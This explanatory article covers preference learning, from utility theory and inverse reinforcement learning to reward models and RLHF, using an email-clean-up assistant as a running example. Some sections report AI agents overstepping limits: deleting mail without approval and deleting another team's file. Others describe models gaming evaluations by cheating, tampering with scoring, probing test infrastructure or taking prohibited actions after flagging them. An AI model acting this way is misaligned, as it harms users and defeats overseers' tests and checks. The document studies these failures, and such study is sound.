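# Preference learning: how AI systems infer what people want and act on it

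## What does it mean for a machine to learn what someone prefers?

Preference learning means training AI systems to infer what people want and act on it. The evidence can be choices, comparisons, ratings, instructions, or almost any other behavior that indicates what someone wants. The subject draws on economics, statistics and philosophy, and its methods now shape search engines, video feeds, chatbots and AI assistants that handle people's email.

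A user might ask an assistant of that last kind, "Look through my inbox and suggest what to archive or delete." Such requests are now ordinary. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) presents this kind of access to general readers as helpful, but warns against letting the assistant send mail without approval. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave her assistant a similarly worded request, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The assistant then deleted mail without waiting for her answer.

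The request has eleven words, and a competent human secretary would fill in a good deal around them:

- She can undo archiving, and perhaps not deletion, so a doubtful message belongs on the archive list.
- "Suggest" leaves the decision with her. If she goes to lunch without replying, her silence is not consent.
- A list of nine thousand separate messages would answer the request and be useless to her.
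- A two-year-old newsletter and a two-year-old receipt look equally stale, but she may need the receipt for her taxes.
- Some messages have no practical use and she would hate to lose them, such as the last few from a parent who has died.
- The helper must read private mail to do the job, and permission to read is not permission to pass anything on.
- If this is a work account, her employer may have rules about what staff must keep.

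### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing above another. "She would rather keep the receipts than have an empty inbox" expresses a preference, while "Receipts are worth keeping" does not, because it isn't tied to a particular person and doesn't compare receipts with anything else.

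A utility function assigns a number to each option in such a ranking, so that u(A) > u(B) whenever she prefers A to B. This works only if her preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose she prefers archiving a message to deleting it, deleting it to leaving it alone, and leaving it alone to archiving it. Then u(archive) would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

The gambles a person would accept can be used to measure the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, an idea that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made precise in 1944. Suppose the present cluttered inbox has a utility of 0 and a clean one with nothing lost has a utility of 1. Suppose also that she would accept a clean-up with at most a 2% risk of destroying something important. At exactly 2% she is indifferent, so 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × u(loss) = 0, which gives u(loss) = −49. For her, the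 loss is 49 times as bad as the clean inbox is good. An assistant that had only the order of the three outcomes could not predict whether she would accept a 1% risk or a 10% one.

A reward function is the machine's counterpart to a person's utility function. It gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is, and the system's objective is to make the total high. Reinforcement learning trains the system by trial and error to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which specifies what the system does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action.

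The same terms apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy. The inbox assistant is also an agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools (here, moving and erasing mail) rather than only answering. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. At home that is the woman who owns the inbox, but at work it may be her employer, whose wishes about old mail could differ from hers.

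### Two uses of the name

"Preference learning" began as the name of a branch of machine learning that predicts rankings. In 2010 Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, in *Preference Learning*, tried to settle the branch's vocabulary, and sorted its ranking problems by the form of the training data and of the prediction:

- Label ranking orders a fixed set of options for each new case: given facts about a traveller, put the types of holiday apartment in the order she would like them.
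- Instance ranking orders new items after training on items with grades: put this year's conference submissions in order, having seen past ones marked from "reject" to "accept".
- Object ranking orders new items after training on examples of one item beating another: put search results in order, treating a page that someone clicked as preferred to nearby pages that she skipped.

Two techniques work for all of these. A system can learn a utility function, which scores each item separately, and then sort by score. Or it can learn to predict which item in each pair is preferred and build a ranking from those predictions. Scoring is often easier to apply, according to *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* (2019), because sorting by score, unlike predicting pairs, can never produce a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Either way, researchers judge the result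 by how well the predicted order matches the true one, for instance by counting the pairs in the wrong order.

The broader use comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with people's values. Here preference learning means finding out what a person or group wants in order to act on their behalf. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) applies the name to a family of methods for training language models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using a second model that has learned to predict people's judgements of its answers.

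The two uses are closely related mathematically. The preference model in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that people prefer one response to the other. This is label ranking, with the prompt as the case and the responses as the options. If a search engine ranks one page too high, the error affects one list. But when a language model is trained against a preference model, training pushes it towards the responses that the preference model overrates, so the errors grow instead of averaging out. A ranking that is good enough to display may therefore not be good enough to optimise, and most of the difficulty in the subject comes from the broad use.

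The ideas behind preference learning are older than the AI systems that use them. Economists once explained choice by quantities of pleasure. In 1909, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure these quantities and replaced them with rankings. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice alone, and von Neumann and Morgenstern then derived numerical utility from preferences. Computer scientists adopted much of this framework, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes. Recommender systems estimated one customer's tastes from the ratings of others. Inverse reinforcement learning, which emerged around 2000, infers from observed behaviour the reward function that would explain it. From 2017, researchers trained large neural networks on people's comparisons, the approach that later produced today's chatbots.

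### What a system can learn from

The owner of the inbox gives off evidence of many kinds, and each leaves something open.

| Evidence | In the inbox | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | She picks the better of two proposed clean-ups | Which of the two she likes more | How much more, and whether either is any good |
| Rating | She gives a clean-up three stars | A rough level of satisfaction | What she was expecting |
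| Demonstration | She sorts fifty messages herself | A whole pattern of choices | Which motive explains the pattern, and which choices were slips |
| Correction | She moves one message off the delete list | That this suggestion was wrong | How many similar messages she would also rescue |
| Instruction | "Keep anything from the bank" | What she thought worth mentioning | What she took for granted |
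| Click | She opens a newsletter | That something drew her attention | Whether she was glad she opened it |
| Past conversation | Last month she mentioned a dispute with her landlord | Background that no single request contains | Whether it still holds |

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a way to interpret different kinds of behaviour by treating each as a choice from a set of options. The system works out what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the machine's own behaviour. It then favours the reward functions under which the person's choice was a good one, allowing for some error.

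In their illustration, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. The unknown reward function has three weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. Someone compares two paths, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the path around. The robot can now discard every reward function that rewards walking on the rug. It has learned nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration rules out more. The person could have steered the robot anywhere, including away from the goal, so a single demonstrated path also eliminates the reward functions that penalize reaching the goal or reward dirtying the rug. In their experiments, demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning.

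All this depends on getting the set of options right, and for most kinds of evidence the system has to guess it. Suppose only the ten newest messages fit on the woman's screen and she opens the third. A system that assumes she chose from the whole inbox will wrongly infer that she passed over messages that weren't on the screen. Ratings can mislead in a similar way. Studies that Jeon and colleagues cite found that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so warm praise for a mediocre clean-up may mean only that she had expected worse.

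People give some of this evidence on purpose and "leak" the rest, in Jeon and colleagues' word. Someone who switches a robot off in a panic wants to stop it now, but she also shows that whatever it was about to do was very bad. Even an empty room can be informative. If a carpet lies across the shortest route and has no footprints on it, people have presumably been taking trouble to walk around it. Leaked evidence is plentiful and takes no extra effort to provide, but it is easy to misread because people did not produce it to teach anyone.

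### Choices, statements and a person's good

Economists distinguish between a person's revealed preferences, which her choices imply, and her stated preferences, which she reports. The two can differ, as when she says she wants fewer newsletters but opens six a day.

Asking people what they want can reveal preferences that their behaviour cannot, even though people don't always act on what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people have preferences between things they will never get to choose between, such as the possible results of a lottery, and that asking is one way to find these out. For example, a woman can say what should happen to her mail after her death, which no record of her clicks would show. However, people may not have an answer ready. On one view in psychology, they construct the preference when asked, so the wording and setting of the question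 help to shape it.

Behaviour has the same weakness. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) discusses four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after joining the company. When the companies enrolled everyone who did not object, 86% to 96% were. Many employees probably never made a decision. If their choices simply revealed their preferences, most would have preferred to stay out under the old rule and most to be in under the new one, which is far less plausible.

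The untrodden carpet is good evidence of a preference because avoiding it took effort. Leaving an old message in an inbox takes none, so nine thousand undeleted messages are very weak evidence that she wants nine thousand messages. A message that she moved by hand into a folder two years ago is much stronger evidence of what she wants.

Even an active, settled choice may be bad for the person who makes it. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. When a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, the two match. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares probably misunderstands the risk, so her choice may not reflect her interests. Similarly, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that a person's click on a link may neither benefit her nor reflect her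 values.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things that an AI system could try to follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do. These can conflict. Suppose the owner of the inbox is in debt and opens every promotion that an online casino sends her. Her instruction does not mention casinos, and she may not have had them in mind when she gave it. Her behaviour suggests that the system should keep the promotions, but her interests suggest that it should delete them. If she were rational and informed, she might want them deleted, though Gabriel notes, following David Hume, that such a person can still want things that harm her. Values might count against feeding a gambling habit and also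 against managing an adult's life without her knowledge. In a case like this, the difference between preferences and values determines what happens to the mail, but according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), alignment research rarely deals with that difference explicitly.

Serving her good directly is also a problem, because someone has to decide which of her wants count, and no amount of data about her behaviour can settle that. If someone else decides for her, the result is paternalism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected can discuss and agree on, and should treat preferences as something people build from their reasons and values. For the casino mail, a good assistant could list the promotions under a separate heading and let her decide.

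## Why can't people simply write down what they want?

The owner of the inbox could write a page of rules about receipts, newsletters and family mail for her assistant to follow to the letter, so that it doesn't have to guess what she wants. The rules would still fall short, for several reasons.

Someone writing rules for how an AI should handle her email wants many things at once, including less clutter, proof of her purchases, some privacy, her memories, and an afternoon free of email. A rule that helps with one of these often gets in the way of another, so she would also have to write down how much of one she would give up for another.

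The trade-offs she would accept change with her circumstances. During a tax audit, she would put up with a thousand newsletters to get one old receipt back.

Much of what people want is tacit, meaning they can act on it but can't state it. A woman looking through her late father's messages might know at a glance which to keep, yet be unable to write a rule that picks out the same ones.

She also can't foresee every case. If an airline goes bankrupt next month, a booking confirmation that her rules treat as junk may become her only evidence for a refund claim.

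More effort would fix only part of this. With another hour of thought, she might think of the case of the bankrupt airline, but she still couldn't put her tacit preferences into words. She would convey those better by sorting some messages herself as examples.

### The burning building

The best-known argument that wishes are hard to write down comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair outside a burning building wants to use it to save his mother, who is inside. The device can't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and throws her body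 into the air, which quickly moves her away from the centre, as he specified.

The device has a "regret button" as a safeguard, and it treats the user pressing that button as an extremely undesirable outcome. A burning beam kills the user before he can reach it. If he had ruled out explosions, his mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

He left out the explosion because people planning a rescue don't consider methods that would kill the person they want to save. He rejects blowing up the building because he pictures the result and sees that she would be dead, not because his brain stores a rule against it. To replace that judgement with rules, he would have to judge every possible course of events in advance and record each verdict, taking into account her survival, her injuries, her state of mind, the family dog and the lives of any rescuers. Yudkowsky concludes that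 there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

Much of the story's force comes from the device searching everything physically possible, with no preference for ordinary solutions. A firefighter who heard the same few words would use the stairs. So the danger in a short wish depends on how widely the system searches for ways to grant it and how much of the speaker's judgement it already shares.

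Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, added the claim that human values are fragile as well as complex. They are complex if a full description of them would be long, and fragile if an error in that description would lose much of what matters. Something can be complex without being fragile. A stew with thirty ingredients has a long recipe, for example, but it is still a meal without the thyme. Yudkowsky holds that leaving out any one of several human values would do much more harm. His example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. The essay mostly states this claim and leaves its defence to his earlier posts, so a good deal of its support for the claim comes from this example.

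### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem, because people often pay others to act for them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. The ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall far short of this. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" looks complete, but neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

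Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of the case, and others because working out and drafting a term did not seem worth the effort. The parties may also omit a term because no court could check whether they had kept it, or leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. All four reasons have close counterparts in the design of AI systems, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

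Contracts can leave things out and still work, because the written terms are only part of the agreement. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that a court might make her pay for the damage, that her employer might fire her, and that she would feel ashamed. Law and custom supply the missing term, and both sides can predict roughly what it will be. A robot whose reward function contains only the written terms has no reason to avoid the vase.

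Adding a rule about vases would fix one case, but a general rule against disturbing anything would go wrong in others. The boxes might hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a lasting solution will need machines that can consult the norms of the people around them, as the worker does.

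Economics also suggests that adding whatever can be measured to a goal can make outcomes worse. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores rewards something schools want, but it can draw effort away from teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to test. A fixed salary may then produce better teaching. In the same way, an accurate but incomplete statement of what someone wants can do more harm than a vaguer one if the agent pursues it harder.

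### What an omission costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically when leaving something out of a robot's goal causes harm. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and the person always wants more of each. The robot's goal includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot pursues the same goal indefinitely and achieves it as fully as those limits allow.

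Their first theorem is that if a robot eventually settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from its goal must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by converting a little more of a missing attribute into one the goal includes, so it would not have settled yet.

For example, suppose a woman has 12 free hours a week for exercise, study and friends. With a, b and c hours on each, her utility is √a + √b + √c, so the first hour of anything is worth more to her than the tenth. She currently spends ten hours with friends and one on each of the others. She asks a scheduling assistant for more exercise and study, and she doesn't mention friends. The assistant moves her hours step by step:

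| Exercise, study, friends (hours) | Stated goal, √a + √b | Her utility, √a + √b + √c |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first the assistant helps her, and she would be right to praise it. Her utility is highest at the even split. After that, the stated score keeps rising while her utility falls, and she ends up worse off than before she asked.

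How much she loses depends on how her wants combine. Here they add up, so a week without friends is worse but still worth something. If they multiplied, as √a × √b × √c, the even split would score 8 and the last row would score 0. Yudkowsky's claim about boredom is, in effect, that some human values multiply.

Her loss is also limited, because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours with friends. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers omitted attributes that can fall much further. It requires that, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded region. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable. Diminishing returns often make this condition hold. A robot pursuing any incomplete goal that increases with the attributes it mentions will then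 eventually bring the person's utility down to any level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete goal that a robot could pursue forever while the person's utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

Money can illustrate this, because balances can go below zero. Suppose the woman divides $12,000 among three accounts, and a balance of x thousand dollars gives her a utility of 1 − e^(−x). An even split gives her a total utility of 2.95. An assistant whose goal covers only two accounts could put $11,000 in each and run up a $10,000 debt in the third. The score for that goal would rise from 1.96 to just under 2, and her total utility would fall to about −22,000.

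These results depend on a fixed goal, a robot that never stops optimising and attributes that compete with one another. Real assistants often stop early, in the part of the table where everyone gains. Changing the assumptions also suggests remedies. If the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, each gain in its score would be a real gain, but someone would first have to tell it which attributes those are.

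The person could instead revise the goal as she goes. In the worst case this fails, because a wasteful robot might destroy much of something she values for a tiny gain before she first checks on it. But if the robot wastes nothing, she can name whatever she most wants a little more of, let it work for a short time and then look again. With her original schedule, one more hour is worth about 0.5 on exercise or study and 0.16 with friends, so her incomplete goal was the right one to start with. Once her time is evenly split, one more hour on any of the three is worth 0.25, and she should tell the assistant to stop.

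### Satisfying the words

Researchers call it specification gaming when a system achieves a goal as stated but defeats its purpose. In the classic case, OpenAI rewarded a reinforcement learning system for scoring points in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, assuming that points would reflect good racing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that the system found it could score highly by circling around targets that earned points, without finishing the race.

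The agents that companies now use for ordinary office and software work can fail in a similar way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, December 2026) describes an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Nothing in the agent's instruction covered the other team's work.

The case comes from tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, which ran each model several times through 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. According to Faisal, another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than specification gaming, because it also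 covers tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect.

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the wording of the tasks can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Some models fill the gaps in an instruction sensibly, like the worker who walks around the vase, while others exploit those gaps.

The wording of instructions matters too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six leading models that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, before the agents had seen any teammate's work, 33% cheated to pass. Passing the tests was a proxy for solving the problem, much as points had been a proxy for racing.

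Forbidding cheating in writing can reduce it without eliminating it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested such rules with 22 models on a set of cybersecurity exercises. The strictest version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one version of the rules. The method also shifted from looking up answers online towards probing the test's infrastructure. The user of the Outcome Pump had the same trouble when he ruled out explosions, although his rule didn't help him at all, while these rules prevented most of the cheating.

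### Do language models already know what people want?

Unlike the Outcome Pump, language models understand English and know a great deal about mothers. Any current chatbot can explain why blowing up the building is a bad way to rescue someone's mother, and nobody had to write that rule down for it.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) considers whether researchers at MIRI should have become more optimistic after GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to follow directions and stay within moral limits fairly well. Barnett argues that MIRI had expected "value identification" to be hard, chiefly because human values are complex. Value identification means producing a function that people can consult for the value of any outcome. This takes more than understanding human values, because a system that understood them might still lie about them or stay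 silent. Barnett does not accuse MIRI of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values. GPT-4 answered when asked, and he took its answers as a fair approximation to such a function.

Yudkowsky's answer is that knowing what people want differs from being motivated by it. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024, he writes that his point about the complexity of values was always about what a superintelligence must be made to want, not what it could predict or understand. A con artist, for example, needs an excellent grasp of what his victims care about. Training can correct a model's false beliefs about people because they lead to bad predictions, but a model can predict people well while pursuing a goal they would hate.

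In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but he finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises, as a person's would. He also grants that GPT-4's behaviour can't show for certain how smarter-than-human systems will behave.

Later tests show that a model can recognise that an action is prohibited and still take it. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, meaning actions that were out of scope or against explicit rules. All five models it tested cheated without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. In other cases it is less clear whether the models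 recognised that they were doing something wrong. When AISI asked them afterwards, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. This could reflect poor judgement or a reluctance to admit fault.

Gray Swan's best results partly support Barnett's side, since a model that cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred is usually acting on what it knows. Neither set of tests can show why a model behaves well, or whether it would still behave well under much stronger pressure to reach a goal.

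Much of the complexity claim still holds despite Barnett's argument. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky claims that an AI its makers must finish "without further looking at humans" would need to contain a large amount of information about what is good. GPT-4 is not a counterexample, because it learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. A short instruction now works much better than it would on the Outcome Pump because the model supplies most of what the instruction leaves out. Developers' written rules for their models also rely on what the model has learned from human writing.

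That background knowledge has two weaknesses. First, a model's judgement may match people's on ordinary cases but go wrong on strange ones, and a system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the strange ones. Second, the knowledge is about people in general. The assistant can know that old receipts sometimes matter, but it needs evidence from this woman to know which of nine thousand messages she would miss.

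## How are preferences worked out from choices?

A single choice is imperfect evidence of what someone wants. A traveller who picks a cheap flight over a more expensive one may care about the money, or she may have misread the departure time. A booking system therefore needs to estimate how likely she would be to make this choice under each possible account of what she wants. If it treated every choice as proof, one mistake could permanently rule out the correct account, and if it ignored every choice that might be a mistake, it would never learn anything.

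### Noisily rational choice

The usual way to make that estimate is to assume noisily rational choice. People pick better options more often, and the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(utility/β), where β is the noise level. As β approaches zero, she always takes the best option. As β grows, her choices become random. (Many papers, including that of Jeon and colleagues, use β for the inverse, so that a high β describes a careful chooser.)

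With two options, A and B, the probabilities have to add up to one, so

P(A) = exp(u(A)/β) / [exp(u(A)/β) + exp(u(B)/β)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(u(A)/β) gives

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/β)]

This is the logistic function, written σ, of the utility difference divided by β. The formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. With β = 1, a traveller picks A half the time if the options are equally good, 73% of the time if A is better by 1, 88% if it is better by 2 and 95% if it is better by 3. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

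This formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding ten to both doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Doubling both utilities and β doesn't change them either. Researchers therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a person is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones, and they often set β to 1.

If she never made mistakes, her choices would show only the order of her preferences, however many flights she booked. But in the model, she makes more mistakes between options that are close in value, so how often she chooses one over the other also measures the size of the gap between them.

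Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming that a person settles for something good enough. Suppose we know only how far her choices fall short of the best option on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this average, the exponential one assumes the least else about her. The more she is willing to fall short, the higher her β.

When the gap is large, the formula overestimates how often people choose the better option, because anyone can press the wrong button. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. With a gap of 5, the plain formula predicts that people choose the better option 99.3% of the time, while their version predicts 94%.

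### Learning from one booking

Suppose the booking system has two hypotheses about the traveller. Either the cheap flight is worth 1 more to her than the dear one, or it is worth 2 less, perhaps because it leaves at five in the morning. The system starts with 50% on each. She picks the cheap flight. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood of what she did, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

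| Value of the cheap flight | Before | Likelihood of her choice | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 50% | σ(1) = 0.73 | 0.365 | 86% |
| −2 | 50% | σ(−2) = 0.12 | 0.060 | 14% |

If she picks the cheap flight again on a similar trip, the probability of the +1 hypothesis rises to 97%. If she picks the expensive one, it falls back to 65%, and the system is uncertain again but has not ruled out any hypothesis.

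How much a choice changes the system's estimate of her preferences depends on how careful the system assumes she is. With β = 4 instead of 1, her first booking would have raised the probability of the +1 hypothesis from 50% to only 60%.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward functions from sequences of choices. Booking a flight is a single choice, but driving across a city takes hundreds, and each makes sense only if you know where the driver is going.

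A simpler method would be to copy the driver by learning which action she takes in each situation. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) call this behavioural cloning in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, and explain that a small early error may lead the copy into a situation the expert never demonstrated. A reward function still applies there, and it can also carry over to new surroundings. For example, researchers who recovered a reward function for foot placement from expert demonstrations could use it to plan a four-legged robot's steps over different terrain.

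In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. The central difficulty they described is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero reward to everything fits any behaviour, since no action could then be a mistake. They therefore favoured a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

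Margins are less help when the behaviour is imperfect, because there may be no reward function under which it is both the best and clearly better than the rest. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used noisily rational choice to get round this. For drivers, their method works as follows:

1. Describe each route by its features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns.
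2. Give each feature a weight. A route's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights.
3. Assume that drivers take each route with probability proportional to exp(reward). This is noisily rational choice with β = 1, and the options are whole routes.
4. Work out how much of each feature the model expects on an average trip, and compare that with the real trips.
5. Raise the weight of any feature that drivers use more than the model expects, lower the weight of any they use less, and repeat until the two match.

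Many probability distributions over routes would match the drivers' averages. The method is called "maximum entropy" because it uses the exponential one, which has the highest entropy and so adds no assumptions beyond those averages.

For example, suppose two routes differ only in that one has a hard left turn, and a driver takes that route on one trip in ten. With a weight of 0 on hard lefts, the model predicts an average of 0.5 per trip. The driver's actual average is 0.1, so the weight should go down. At −0.4 the model predicts 0.40, which is still too high. The weight settles at about −2.2, where the model predicts 0.1.

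Ziebart's team fitted the model to satellite tracking data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road map had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. The team then gave the model the start and end of 7,403 trips held out from training. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4%, so travel time explained most of what the drivers did, and the learned weights added a modest improvement. The weights are good for prediction, but we can't tell from them whether a driver avoids hard lefts because she dislikes them or out of habit.

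The result also depends on what counts as an option. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. If drivers choose among whole routes, each route has a probability of one third. If they choose at each junction, the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues point out that an earlier type of model, which worked junction by junction, could give the best route a lower probability than a worse one simply because of where the roads branch.

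The original method suits road maps because a turn leads where the driver expects. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the method can treat a chance result as intended. Osa and colleagues describe a later version that corrects this by requiring each choice to be independent of events that had not yet happened.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged simulated robot, but most people would recognise one if they saw it. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, made use of this by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. Three processes ran side by side:

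- The robot practised, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to collect more predicted reward.
- People compared pairs of clips taken from that practice.
- A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their answers by giving each clip a score.

The reward model learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted. For each comparison, the loss is

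−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where r is the model's score. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the person actually made. If the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it has them the wrong way round by 2 points, 2.13. Training on thousands of comparisons moves the scores towards values under which people's choices look likely.

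The simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour. Contractors made most of the comparisons for eight standard robotics tasks, where 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the tasks' true reward functions. Results on seven Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In one, Q*bert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

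People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When they compared clips only at the start, the reward model captured just part of the goal, and the policy learned to score well on that part alone. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long rallies.

### InstructGPT and the penalty for drifting

OpenAI later used the same approach to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different task from helping someone. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as labellers and trained GPT-3 in three steps to produce a new model, InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes these steps, which became the standard method for RLHF.

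1. Labellers wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. A reward model learned to predict the comparisons, using the loss given above.
3. The model from the imitation step answered about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to score higher with the reward model.

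The last step includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Training tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Papers usually call it β, but it has nothing to do with how noisy people are.) The reward model has seen only responses like those of the starting model, and its scores become unreliable further away.

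Suppose the starting model gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20%, and the reward model scores B higher by 1. With λ = 5, training would ideally raise B from 20% to 23%. With λ = 1, B rises to 40%, and with λ = 0.2, to 97%. A weak penalty is best if the reward model's score for B is accurate, but if the score is too high, a weak penalty lets a small scoring error make the model give B almost every time.

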